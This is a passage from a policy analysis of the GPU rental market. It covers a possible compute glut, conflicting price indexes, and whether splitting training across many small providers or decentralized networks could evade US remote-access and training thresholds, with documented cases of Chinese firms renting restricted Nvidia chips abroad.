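Surplus capacity at SpaceX's Colossus cluster in Memphis went to a single large customer, even though the hardware was awkward to use. Musk's AI company xAI used less than half of the cluster's capacity in 2025, according to internal documents described in TechRadar's *'Sell compute because we can't compete'*. In 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 GPUs, about 13 times as many as Vast.ai's entire marketplace. The cluster's mix of GPU types made it inefficient for training, as Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* explains, so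 Anthropic rented it to run finished models.

But Anthropic made this deal when it was desperately short of computing power. In a glut, large buyers might have too much themselves. Waters also cites a CNBC report that Microsoft is cutting its list of neocloud suppliers to a few important ones. A neocloud that loses Microsoft may find another large buyer, but smaller companies will have a harder time.

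A long slump could also concentrate the market. The research firm GlobalData expects neoclouds without strong backing to merge or be bought, according to IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026). Their chips would then belong to larger companies, which are easier for a government to supervise. Bankruptcies could have the opposite effect if lenders sold the servers in small lots.

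Some decentralized networks pay hosts in tokens even when their machines are idle, which could attract many hosts during a glut. But a token's price depends partly on how much investors expect people to spend on the network's computing, so it may fall along with rents. If a network pays out a fixed number of tokens, each new host also reduces the others' share.

This argument is plausible but not certain, because token prices often move for reasons unrelated to computing. A crypto boom during a GPU glut would make these networks much more attractive.

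### Earlier surpluses

#### The end of Ethereum mining

Ethereum is the largest cryptocurrency network after Bitcoin. Until 15 September 2022, people could earn its currency by running calculations on GPUs, and miners around the world had bought millions of cards to do so. That day the network switched to a system that needed no mining, and the cards immediately lost their main source of income.

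Many miners turned to smaller cryptocurrencies. The total rewards there did not grow with the number of miners, so each card earned much less, often not enough to pay for its electricity. Token rewards on compute networks could be diluted in the same way. Other miners switched off their machines or sold their cards, many of them to gamers.

Renting out mining GPUs for AI was difficult. Most were gaming cards with far less memory than a data-center GPU. Mining needs very little communication between a card and the rest of the computer, so miners had often attached many cards to one cheap processor through slow connections. These machines needed a new processor, more memory and better internet access before they were of much use to an AI developer. CoreWeave began as an Ethereum miner, but it became a neocloud by buying data-center GPUs, not by renting out its old mining rigs.

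Some former mining cards could have ended up on marketplaces, which still list many gaming cards, but it is unclear how many did. A glut now might move more capacity to marketplaces than the mining episode did, because an H100 server already has the memory and connections that renters want. Its owner could list it in an afternoon.

#### H100 rents from 2023 to 2025

The long fall in H100 rental prices is a better test because it involved the relevant chips. The prices below are from SemiAnalysis, in dollars per GPU-hour. The contract and on-demand ranges cover the middle half of prices.

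| Period | One-year contract | On-demand | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | – | – |
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | – | 6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 3.90 | 4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.85–3.15 | 3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 2.50–3.00 | 3.34 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.82 |
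| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | Sold out | 2.80 |

The middle of the contract range fell by 44%, from $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025. In February 2024, Knight reported in *Nvidia AI GPU buyers are selling surplus hardware as supply constraints ease* that some companies were already reselling their H100s and renting from Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead. Their demand moved to the largest sellers, while their used chips went to other buyers.

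The number of GPU providers that Nanos and colleagues tracked grew by more than two-thirds as rental prices fell. But the providers they left out of their review had only about 5% of the market, so those providers can't have taken much of the surplus.

The evidence from Akash is even less favorable to the idea that low rents fill marketplaces. The same reviewers tried and failed to rent an H100 there in 2025, when rents were near their lowest, and the H100 bids of November 2026 came after rents had risen. Akash is one small network, and its software may have improved, but the timing fits the expectation that people go into the rental business when it pays well.

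Still, this may not have been a glut in the strict sense. The $1.70 rent was well above the 91 cents per GPU-hour needed to pay for the server over four years, and an efficient owner might have covered the other costs too. A deeper fall in rents might have pushed more owners toward marketplaces.

The fall in rents ended sooner than many people expected. In October 2025, Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* reported a warning from the software company Cast AI that prices would drop sharply in the coming quarters. Contract rents reached their low that month and then began to rise.

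#### China's idle data centers

Chinese local governments and companies built hundreds of AI data centers in 2023 and 2024, and by early 2025 many were largely idle. Some were in remote regions with slow connections to customers, and some had chips or networks that AI developers did not want. In 2025 the Chinese government began planning a national network to sell their spare capacity, with state-owned telecommunications companies connecting the centers.

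Such a network is a kind of marketplace, since it offers many owners' machines through one system. But the state would organize it and could easily require every seller and renter to identify themselves. It is unclear whether many of the idle centers also listed their machines on ordinary marketplaces. A local government with political reasons to keep a data center open may not behave like a private owner with a loan to repay.

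The Chinese surplus also shows that idle GPUs can't always replace the ones people want. By autumn 2026 Chinese companies needed well over 5 million AI chips a year and could get at most 3.5 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. They were renting Nvidia's best chips in Southeast Asia on long leases and negotiating for more in Europe.

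### Rents in 2026

GPU rental prices rose for most of 2026. SemiAnalysis explains that AI agents and image and video generators increased demand for computing, and that AI companies renewed their old H100 contracts instead of giving the chips back. Rising memory prices made servers more expensive, and some operators delayed or canceled new clusters.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) calculated that by October rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, Asianet Newsable reported. The firm used data from Ornn, which tracks the price of computing. Musk told investors that month that SpaceX could rent out its computing "several times over" and had not been able to find spare GPUs to rent for itself, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight*.

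#### Why the price indexes disagree

The indexes differ even on the direction of prices. In the first quarter of 2026, SemiAnalysis found that one-year H100 contracts were getting much more expensive, while its composite index stayed near $2.80. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that Ornn's data showed the H100 falling to about 23% below its January price in the same quarter. 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) reports that Silicon Data showed the price rising from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 by August.

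Much of the disagreement arises because the sources measure different prices. Companies negotiate contracts privately, so SemiAnalysis gets its contract prices by asking more than 100 buyers and sellers. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Ornn tracks completed rentals. Sarı uses the prices providers post on their websites, which exclude negotiated deals. Posted prices react slowly, and SemiAnalysis finds that they often follow contract prices.

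The mix of sellers also affects the measured price. On 5 November Sarı found the H200 listed at prices from $2.09 per GPU-hour at a small provider to $13.78 at Microsoft. Sarı takes the median across providers, which counts each equally, whereas SemiAnalysis gives hyperscalers more weight in its composite. The composite also filters out sudden price jumps and phases in new survey results, so it is likely to react slowly.

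These choices can make the same offer look cheap or expensive. In late November SpaceX was asking about $5 per GPU-hour for H200s. Parekh describes this as 23% below the market rate of $6.53, but it is 8% above the median of $4.61 that Sarı found at the beginning of the month.

Some of the confusion comes from careless reporting. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* puts the H200's rent increase since January at 143%, but that number seems to be a16z's estimate of how far rents exceeded what one would expect for an aging chip. Asianet Newsable lists that estimate separately from the 160% increase.

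No single index can therefore establish that a glut has begun. The evidence would be more convincing if contract prices, completed short rentals and the share of idle machines all indicated one.

### The market since November 2026

On 30 November 2026 The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply" over the preceding weeks. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* gives the details. An unnamed executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40%. Eugene Cheah, the head of a similar company, Featherless AI, had just agreed leases of three to five years at up to 20% below the October average. Both companies rent chips, so they benefit when sellers believe prices are falling.

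The data on short rentals show a similar but smaller change. Ornn's B200 price fell by 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, then recovered slightly. Its B300 price was down 24% from a mid-October peak, according to Parekh. SpaceX cut its asking price for small clusters of B200s and B300s from about $15 to between $10 and $12. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that analysts at New Street Research do not consider this a collapse, because it only brings small customers' prices close to what Anthropic and Google already pay.

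At an event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. This is weak evidence of a glut, since people with spare capacity have the best reason to attend.

Similar falls have reversed before. Ornn's B200 price dropped 31% in three weeks, from $6.11 on 30 May to $4.22 on 21 June, according to finanzen.at's *Sinkende GPU-Spotpreise werfen Fragen zur Bewertung der NVIDIA-Aktie auf* (2026). By October the price was more than twice its January level. The B200's November fall is much smaller than the June one.

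Rents also remain high. The B300 rented for $7.19 per GPU-hour in late November, up from $4.55 a year earlier, on an index from the start-up Liquid Compute cited in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that customers renewing leases on H100s and H200s were paying up to twice their original rate, as Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reported. In October SpaceX's finance chief claimed that the company's new machines paid for themselves in less than a year. If that is roughly right, rents could fall by a third and still cover the full cost. Prices are softening, but this is not yet a glut as defined here.

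A glut could still develop in 2027. JPMorgan expects shipments of new AI chips to rise by 43% that year, to 23.3 million, according to Parekh. Demand may not keep up. An economist quoted in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026) says that the prices AI companies charge their customers have fallen sharply and that the firms that use AI most are slowing their spending fastest.

#### Whether the remote access rule is a cause

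Sellers in Asia blame the remote access rule for at least part of the surplus. Companies have offered thousands of B300s for sale since the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule on 16 November. Jack Duhamel, president of the hardware marketplace GPU Mart, linked these offers directly to the rule, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules*. One seller had told GPU Mart the same thing. Two other people said the chips seemed to have been intended for data centers with Chinese customers.

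The rule also disrupted plans for new data centers. Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026), which relays reports by the Financial Times and others, describes a halt in server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. It also describes a hold on a $480 million loan for chips that were to serve the Chinese company ByteDance.

But prices started falling before the rule. Ornn's B300 price peaked in mid-October, and its H200 and B200 prices peaked in early November. Ronit Jain, Liquid Compute's chief executive, attributes the Asian surplus to the rule but also told Bloomberg that B300 prices were already falling in October, according to The Business Times. Jain is building an exchange for computing capacity and gains from attention to such price movements.

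An earlier restriction may have contributed. Nvidia had told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. The rule applied only to new deals, but an operator in Singapore complained that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States. The SpaceX surplus has different causes. Parekh reports that Anthropic is not renewing its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and that SpaceX wants to fill its machines before a wave of newer chips arrives. Musk disputes that Anthropic is cutting back.

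The rule therefore probably explains many of the Asian sales and made an existing decline worse. Its full effect may come after the licensing deadline in February 2027. Data centers that fail to get a license will then have idle machines while their former Chinese customers look for new suppliers.

#### Where the spare capacity is going

Jain told Bloomberg that Asian data centers are trying to rent their surplus to American buyers through brokers. SpaceX is offering the 50,000 H200s to other customers for early 2027. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* notes that nobody has yet identified confirmed buyers for the Asian chips. These sellers are looking for large customers first, as expected of owners who don't want to split up their clusters.

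An operator in Malaysia or Singapore may also find it easier to rent its hardware to an American company than to sell it, because a sale would usually need a license even if the buyer were in the same country.

None of these accounts mentions owners listing the surplus on peer-to-peer marketplaces. That is only modest evidence that they aren't doing so, because a reporter is unlikely to notice a host who added eight GPUs to Vast.ai. CCIR's regular collection of Vast.ai listings would be better evidence. A lasting rise in H200, B200 and B300 offers there after mid-November would be the most direct sign that marketplaces are receiving some of the surplus.

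Small-scale reselling has already begun. Brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups had rented more servers than they needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). A start-up that sublets the extra servers becomes a reseller, perhaps for the first time, and still has to pay its own supplier every month.

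## Splitting a large job among many small providers

A customer who needs more GPUs than one small provider has can rent from several. If each provider applies a threshold only to its own rentals, no one counts the customer's total. Bank customers exploited the same weakness by keeping deposits below the $10,000 reporting limit. Egan and Heim note that splitting deposits to avoid reports is now a crime in the United States.

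A computing job can be harder to split than a bank deposit. Ten deposits of $9,000 are worth as much as one of $90,000, but ten groups of 75 GPUs can replace a cluster of 750 only if the customer can divide the job. Training a single model is hard to divide, but many other jobs are easy to split.

### How many blocks it takes

Suppose an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is about 40% of its top speed. At that speed, a single block of 757 H100s, just under the remote access rule's threshold, would need more than ten years for the 10^26 operations that the 2023 executive order set as its training threshold. To finish in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, a developer would need:

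10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) = about 32,000 H100s

The training run would be split into 43 blocks of 757 chips, and each block would do 2.3% of the work. B200s would give nearly the same number of blocks, because a block contains fewer chips when the chips are faster.

A customer who only wanted to avoid a training report could use far fewer providers. In Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider first issues a warning at half the threshold, so three providers that each ran a third of the job would never issue one. But each would supply more than 10,000 H100s. A Chinese company renting that many outside the United States would far exceed the remote access limit at all three, so it would need the 43 blocks.

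The sellers of these blocks could not be very small. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's older test, a restricted-country company may not use more than half of a data center's capacity, so a site would need at least 1,514 H100s to rent out 757 of them. The job would require 43 such sites, run by 43 medium-sized neoclouds or by fewer companies with several unconnected sites each. Marketplace hosts would be a poor substitute, because the job needs about 4,000 eight-GPU servers, and its 32,000 H100s are nearly twice the number of GPUs of all kinds that Vast.ai reports.

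The 43 sites might count as linked data centers if the customer's software made them all work together, but an operator who saw only its own block would have little reason to suspect that they were linked. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) names the threshold and how the rule adds up capacity as key issues for companies to comment on.

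### Whether separate blocks can work as one

During training, the chips process a batch of data, adjust the model slightly and share the adjustment with each other before continuing. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second for links inside a server and tens of gigabytes per second for links between servers in a cluster. Ordinary internet connections carry hundreds of megabits per second, roughly a thousand times less than the links between servers.

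The chips also have to wait for each other, so one slow or broken machine can stop the whole job. This happens often even in a purpose-built cluster. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Independent hosts who can leave at any time would make the problem much worse.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how slow connections would affect the training of a model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second, the machines would take about eight days to share a single update. Training takes about 235,000 updates, so it would last about 5,000 years.

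Low-communication methods make the machines share data less often. In DiLoCo (Douillard et al., 2023), each site trains its own complete copy of the model for many steps. The sites then combine their changes and continue from the same updated model. Douillard et al. found that the sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Developers can also compress what they send, such as by using 4 bits for each number instead of 32.

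Exchanging data only once every 500 steps and sending it as 4-bit numbers together cut the traffic by a factor of 4,000. If these methods work as well on a very large model as they did in tests, the communication in Epoch AI's example would take well over a year on the home connection, but only about three days in total if each site had a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Slow connections would then be a serious obstacle for someone with a server at home and a fairly minor one for 43 professional data centers.

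The loss of quality grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one copy of the model to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Simply extending that trend gives a factor of six for 10,000 sites and about two for 43 blocks, so 43 blocks would need six months to match 90 days on one large cluster. Finishing in 90 days would take about 105 blocks, more than twice as many, because each extra block adds to the loss. Newer methods may reduce this loss. *SPICE* (2026) reports that exchanging fewer numbers with more partners limits the decline in quality as copies are added.

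DiLoCo also requires each site to have enough memory for the whole model. A block of 757 H100s has plenty, but a desktop computer with one gaming card does not. To use such machines, developers have to give each one a few of the model's layers and pass intermediate results between them. Passing these results normally creates far too much traffic for internet connections, though Avraham and colleagues compressed it about a hundredfold.

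### The largest runs so far

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates large companies that connect their own distant clusters from communities that train models over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches an example of the first kind, a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites. Those sites would belong to companies that governments already know, so the second group is the relevant one for small sellers.

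The table shows four of its largest runs, organized by Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Covenant AI (the company behind the Templar network) and Pluralis Research. The operation counts are estimates from the usual formula, six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model learns from). The last column shows how long one block of 757 H100s would take to do the same number of operations at the speed assumed above.

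| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Hardware | Who could take part | One block of 757 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s in 14 nodes | Approved partners | 2 days |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | – | Approved partners | 11 days |
| Covenant-72B (Templar) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least eight B200s per participant | Anyone | 18 days |
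| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 nodes, mostly consumer GPUs | Anyone | 1 day |

Even the largest of these runs used less than 0.5% of the operations in the 2023 threshold. A restricted-country company could do that much computation at a single data center in under three weeks without passing the remote access limit, so it would gain nothing by splitting a job of this size. If it kept the same block of GPUs for two years, it could do about 2 × 10^25 operations, which Epoch AI associates with GPT-4-generation models.

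*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind, by its own account, in both computing and model size. Each participant trained for 30 steps and then sent its changes, compressed more than 146-fold. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained in an ordinary cluster on nearly twice as many tokens. The two models differed in their data and training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the slow links, but it does show that training over the internet can produce a usable large model.

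Pluralis-8B is closer to what small marketplace hosts could do. In 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the training stayed close to a reference run in a single cluster. Avraham and colleagues report that it was 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s, after adjusting for the computing power of the participating machines. But the network processed only about 170,000 tokens per second, which is the useful work of about 22 H100s, or fewer than three servers. At the same rate per node, doing 10^26 operations in 90 days would take nearly half a million nodes. The real number might be lower, because this estimate counts all 330 contributors, who were probably not all connected at once.

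#### Approved partners and open participation

Prime Intellect and Nous Research approved the participants in their runs, so they could in principle tell a government who supplied the computing and how much. In the open runs, anyone with suitable hardware could join. A participant might rent one server from a cloud company, and the company could verify the participant's identity perfectly without learning that the server was part of a larger run. No single customer rented all the computing, so no provider could report anyone as its user.

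Open runs still relied on companies. Participants in Covenant-72B exchanged their changes through Cloudflare's storage service, and software on the Bittensor blockchain scored the contributions and rewarded the contributors. Pluralis Research's system has a single admission service, which checks each machine's software and assigns the machine part of the model. Such a company could count the machines in a run, even without knowing their owners' names.

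It would be harder to say who should file a report on Pluralis-8B, because each participant held only part of the model. Avraham and colleagues say no single party ever had all of it. The 2024 proposal would have providers report a foreign person who trains a large model, a description that does not easily fit hundreds of contributors.

An open run is a poor way to train a model in secret, because the organizers have to attract participants, who know what they have joined. A company that wanted to hide would more likely rent all the blocks itself, perhaps under several names. This would also be technically easier, because the company could choose similar machines that stay connected and would not have to guard against strangers sending bad results. A determined customer might therefore be able to do more than the public runs suggest, but would still have to arrange dozens of large rentals,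 each of which could attract questions.

### How far this could grow

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing behind the largest AI models. But the computing used in internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. They would reach 10^26 operations much sooner, around the end of 2027, if they grew 20-fold a year starting from Covenant-72B in March 2026.

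The two 2026 runs in the table give no sign that growth has continued at that pace. Covenant-72B is within the range Epoch AI gave for earlier runs, and Pluralis-8B is below it.

Epoch AI does not expect slow connections to stop the growth soon. It estimates that stronger compression would have let INTELLECT-1's participants train a model with 64 times as much computing. Sending updates while the machines kept working could multiply that by another four, for a total of about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, or 15% of the 2023 threshold. Epoch AI warns that developers have not tested many of these methods at scale or in combination.

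The harder problem is finding enough machines. Templar had the largest active network Epoch AI could find, with a measured useful speed of 9 × 10^17 operations per second. That is about the speed of three blocks of 757 H100s, and at that rate 10^26 operations would take three and a half years. The 32,000 H100s in the example are only 0.2% of the world total, which Epoch AI puts at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, but most of those chips are in use or under contract to someone else.

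Epoch AI uses two older networks to estimate how many machines an internet project might attract. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to medical research, could have done 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak. A network with as much invested in it as Bitcoin's could do about 3 × 10^27. Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that training networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, and that the current growth could last three to six years. The estimate of three to six years looks too long, since at 20-fold a year even the 5,000-fold increase in training compute that Epoch AI considers possible would take less than three years.

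The 2023 threshold falls between the two estimates. A network the size of Folding@home would fall short of it by a factor of five, while one the size of Bitcoin would pass it easily. Epoch AI thinks training runs over the internet are unlikely to catch up with the largest models this decade, but they could pass a threshold that stays at its 2023 level without catching up. Epoch AI also concludes that rules that depend on training taking place in large data centers cannot reliably control models small enough to train without them.

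### Jobs that need no joining up

A GPU job is easy to split among many providers when its pieces don't have to communicate. Running a finished model is the clearest case. If the model fits on one eight-GPU server, a company can run 4,000 copies on 4,000 servers, and it makes little difference whether the servers are in one building or belong to 500 different hosts. A training threshold does not count this work. The remote access rule counts all of it except computing used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, but it adds up chips only within a single data center or across linked ones.

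Developers can divide part of training in the same way. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer uses the scores to improve the model. The machines that produce the attempts can work separately, using a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes. According to Epoch AI, the machines making the attempts used four times as much computing as those updating the model, so about 80% of the work could be spread among many providers. A provider would struggle to recognize this work as training because, from outside, it looks like ordinary use of a finished model.

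Developers also run many experiments before they train the final version of a model. Egan and Heim estimate that a model's total computing can be two to four times that of its final training run. A developer could send these experiments to different sellers and keep its own best cluster for the final run, so that no seller supplies anywhere near enough computing to reach a training threshold.

Some dangerous work, such as training the less advanced models that might help with biological or chemical weapons, is too small to need splitting. A customer could train one of these models on a few rented servers. Lowering the threshold enough to cover such work would also cover a great many ordinary customers.

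## Who has used these routes so far

Chinese companies have rented large numbers of restricted Nvidia chips outside China, and journalists have documented some of the deals in detail. In most of these deals, the customer rented hundreds of servers in a single data center. A few involved brokers, crypto payments or a newly registered local company, and these are the closest examples of customers using the know-your-customer gap at the small end of the market.

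### Brokers and crypto payments

In August 2024 Raffaele Huang of The Wall Street Journal reported how Chinese AI developers were using chips they could not import. Law in Action's *US-China Locked in Perpetual Cat and Mouse Game* reprints much of the article. One person Huang describes is Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner who persuaded investors in Dubai and the United States to pay for H100 servers. In June 2024 Aw's company installed more than 300 of these servers in a data center in Brisbane, Australia. Three weeks later the servers were running AI jobs for a company in Beijing.

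At the standard eight GPUs per server, that is at least 2,400 H100s, and the servers would have cost roughly $80 million. Aw was a very different kind of seller from the typical Vast.ai host, who has about 12 GPUs. The machines were all in one building and served one customer, much as they would have at a neocloud.

Aw and others arranged payment in an unusual way, through platforms where the buyer and seller agree on terms in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The public record shows each party only as a string of letters and numbers, and the buyer pays in cryptocurrency. Aw told Huang that even he might not know who the buyer was. He and others said Chinese AI companies often buy through subsidiaries in Singapore or elsewhere, so the buyer's name might not have revealed much either.

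This anonymity had limits. Huang could report that the customer was in Beijing, and Aw knew a good deal about the next one. According to The Asia Business Daily's *China's AI Chip Import Blockade Solution*, Aw was raising money in Saudi Arabia and South Korea for a cluster of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, for a Singapore company with a Chinese parent. Investors who put up tens of millions of dollars usually want to know who will rent the chips, so a seller on this scale may find it harder than a host with one server to avoid knowing its customer.

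Lawyers told the Journal that the buyers, sellers and middlemen were not breaking any laws. *China Gains Secret Access To Nvdia Microchips By Renting Computers* (Shedlock, 2024) quotes Aw's defense that his customers were, "legally speaking", Singapore companies. That defense would fail under the remote access rule, which is based on the customer's ultimate parent. It may also have been weaker in 2024 than the lawyers thought, because the Bureau of Industry and Security now maintains that some rentals of this kind have been violations since October 2023. Whether the Brisbane deal was one of them would depend on whom Aw's company bought the servers for and how much of the site's capacity the Beijing company used.

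#### Edge Matrix Computing and io.net

The Journal's other examples were networks, including Edge Matrix Computing (EMC), a decentralized compute network. *No Way It Won't Work*, a Bloomingbit article based partly on the company's own material, lists more than 3,000 GPUs on 274 EMC nodes, or about 11 per node. The GPUs include A100s and two models of gaming card, so the total overstates how much restricted hardware the network had.

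EMC also advertised a cluster of 1,024 H100s. The cluster's aggregate TPP is 16.2 million, about a third above the remote access threshold, so a single customer could have exceeded the threshold without renting from the small hosts. Bloomingbit reported that EMC had an annual income of about $15 million. If all of that came from renting out H100s at $3 an hour, it would equal about 570 of them rented around the clock. That income is small for a neocloud, but nearly five times what renters spent on Akash in 2025.

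Bloomingbit also relays the Journal's report that Chinese developers turned to decentralized networks after Amazon's cloud business blocked them, which is the Journal's most direct evidence that refused customers move to other sellers. According to the Journal, the large clouds' own policies might make it difficult for some Chinese customers to rent the most advanced chips. One seller told the Journal that its number of Chinese customers had risen significantly since late 2023, and that they often asked whether its data centers had Nvidia chips.

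This is what Lawler and the Senate sponsors would predict, but neither account gives the number of customers who moved or how much they rented. A customer whom Amazon turned away might also have gone to another hyperscaler instead of a network. According to Quartz's *Nvidia chips are banned in China*, Chinese AI firms had reportedly rented Nvidia servers from Google and Microsoft as well.

The second network, io.net, had more than 40,000 chips at the time. It advertised in its user guide that it had no know-your-customer restrictions, which let customers start a cluster in less than 90 seconds. io.net may have meant this mainly as a promise of speed, since most lawful customers also dislike waiting, but it is the clearest known example of a large seller using the absence of checks to attract business. The advertisement does not show that any restricted company was a customer.

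### A local company as the customer

A second Journal investigation, *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), describes a more conventional way of hiding. A Chinese AI developer rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. In March 2025, four of its engineers flew there from Beijing with 15 hard drives each. The drives held the training data, which would have taken months to send over the internet. The engineers later took home several hundred gigabytes of results, including the finished model's parameters.

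The developer had first used the same data center in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Later that year, Nvidia and its vendors began auditing users of their chips more strictly, and the data center asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead. Both sides thought this would attract less scrutiny. The developer registered a company in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

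The data center knew who its customer was and suggested a way to hide the customer's identity from others. Identity checks are meant to give the seller information it lacks, so a stricter one would have changed little unless someone outside the data center also traced the holding company to its owner. The 2024 proposal's search for beneficial owners and the remote access rule's question about indirect control are both meant to trace such ownership, but both rely on the data center to answer honestly.

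Nvidia's audits made the developer set up a new company, and its engineers spread the hard drives over four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs. But the developer stayed with the same data center. It had spent more than eight weeks preparing its data and software for the trip, knowing that major changes would be hard once the data had left China. Moving to dozens of small hosts would have meant getting the data to all of them, so it was much easier for a company in this position to sign under a new name than to change suppliers.

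After the article appeared, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law, Fortune (2025) reported. Renting the servers was not obviously illegal under US law. Huang and Lin write that the layers of intermediaries between Nvidia and the final user make it hard to tell whether anyone has broken US rules.

Huang and Lin also mention a Beijing technology firm that took over a lease on 200 AI servers in Malaysia. The data center had set these aside for an American cloud company. They do not explain why the American company didn't take the servers, but this is the only documented case in which a Chinese customer picked up capacity intended for someone else. If a glut left many more servers without their expected tenants, deals like this would probably become more common, and they would happen inside ordinary data centers.

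### Large contracts in the open

Other Chinese companies made little effort to hide. INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up Tan uses as an example of scale, develops AI for finance and health. It rented Nvidia chips from the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat, which got them through Aivres, an Nvidia partner that builds servers. Lawyers considered the whole chain legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. INF Tech was not on the Entity List, so screening its name would not have stopped the deal.

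Indosat installed 32 racks with 72 GPUs each, or 2,304 in all. It bought them because a Chinese customer wanted them, rather than renting out idle machines. According to a version of the article on 3DTested, they cost about $100 million and the customer had signed up before the purchase.

Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, made a much bigger deal in December 2025. It agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s from a Japanese cloud provider, as Tan reports. The contract with the provider, Datasection, is worth about 380 times what renters spent on Akash in all of 2025.

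Tan also says Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, are training their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Much of the new capacity that American companies are building there will serve Chinese customers, who have reserved it for five to seven years. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have also sought restricted technology through cloud services in third countries.

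More such contracts were planned before the remote access rule. In 2026 Chinese developers began negotiating to rent systems with Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*. The New York Times has reported that a Malaysian data center known as A201 is due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* relays that the center will probably serve a large Chinese technology company.

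People in the industry told the Journal that these companies' earlier rentals of whole Blackwell clusters were costly and awkward. Renters may have to wait for access, and they can't customize the machines as freely as an owner can. Machines scattered across marketplace hosts would presumably suit these companies even less.

### The rentals and the thresholds

The remote access threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP did not exist when these customers signed their contracts, but it is a useful measure of size. The totals in the table are based on 15,832 TPP for an H100 and about 36,000 for a B200, with eight GPUs per server where the source gives only the number of servers. The chip model in the two Malaysian cases is unknown, so their totals are calculated as if the servers held H100s.

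| Customer | Location or provider | GPUs | TPP (millions) | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing company, through Aw | Brisbane | 2,400 H100s | 38 | 3.2 |
| Chinese AI developer | Malaysia | 2,400, if H100s | 38 | 3.2 |
| Beijing technology firm | Malaysia | 1,600, if H100s | 25 | 2.1 |
| INF Tech | Indosat, Indonesia | 2,304 B200s | 83 | 6.9 |
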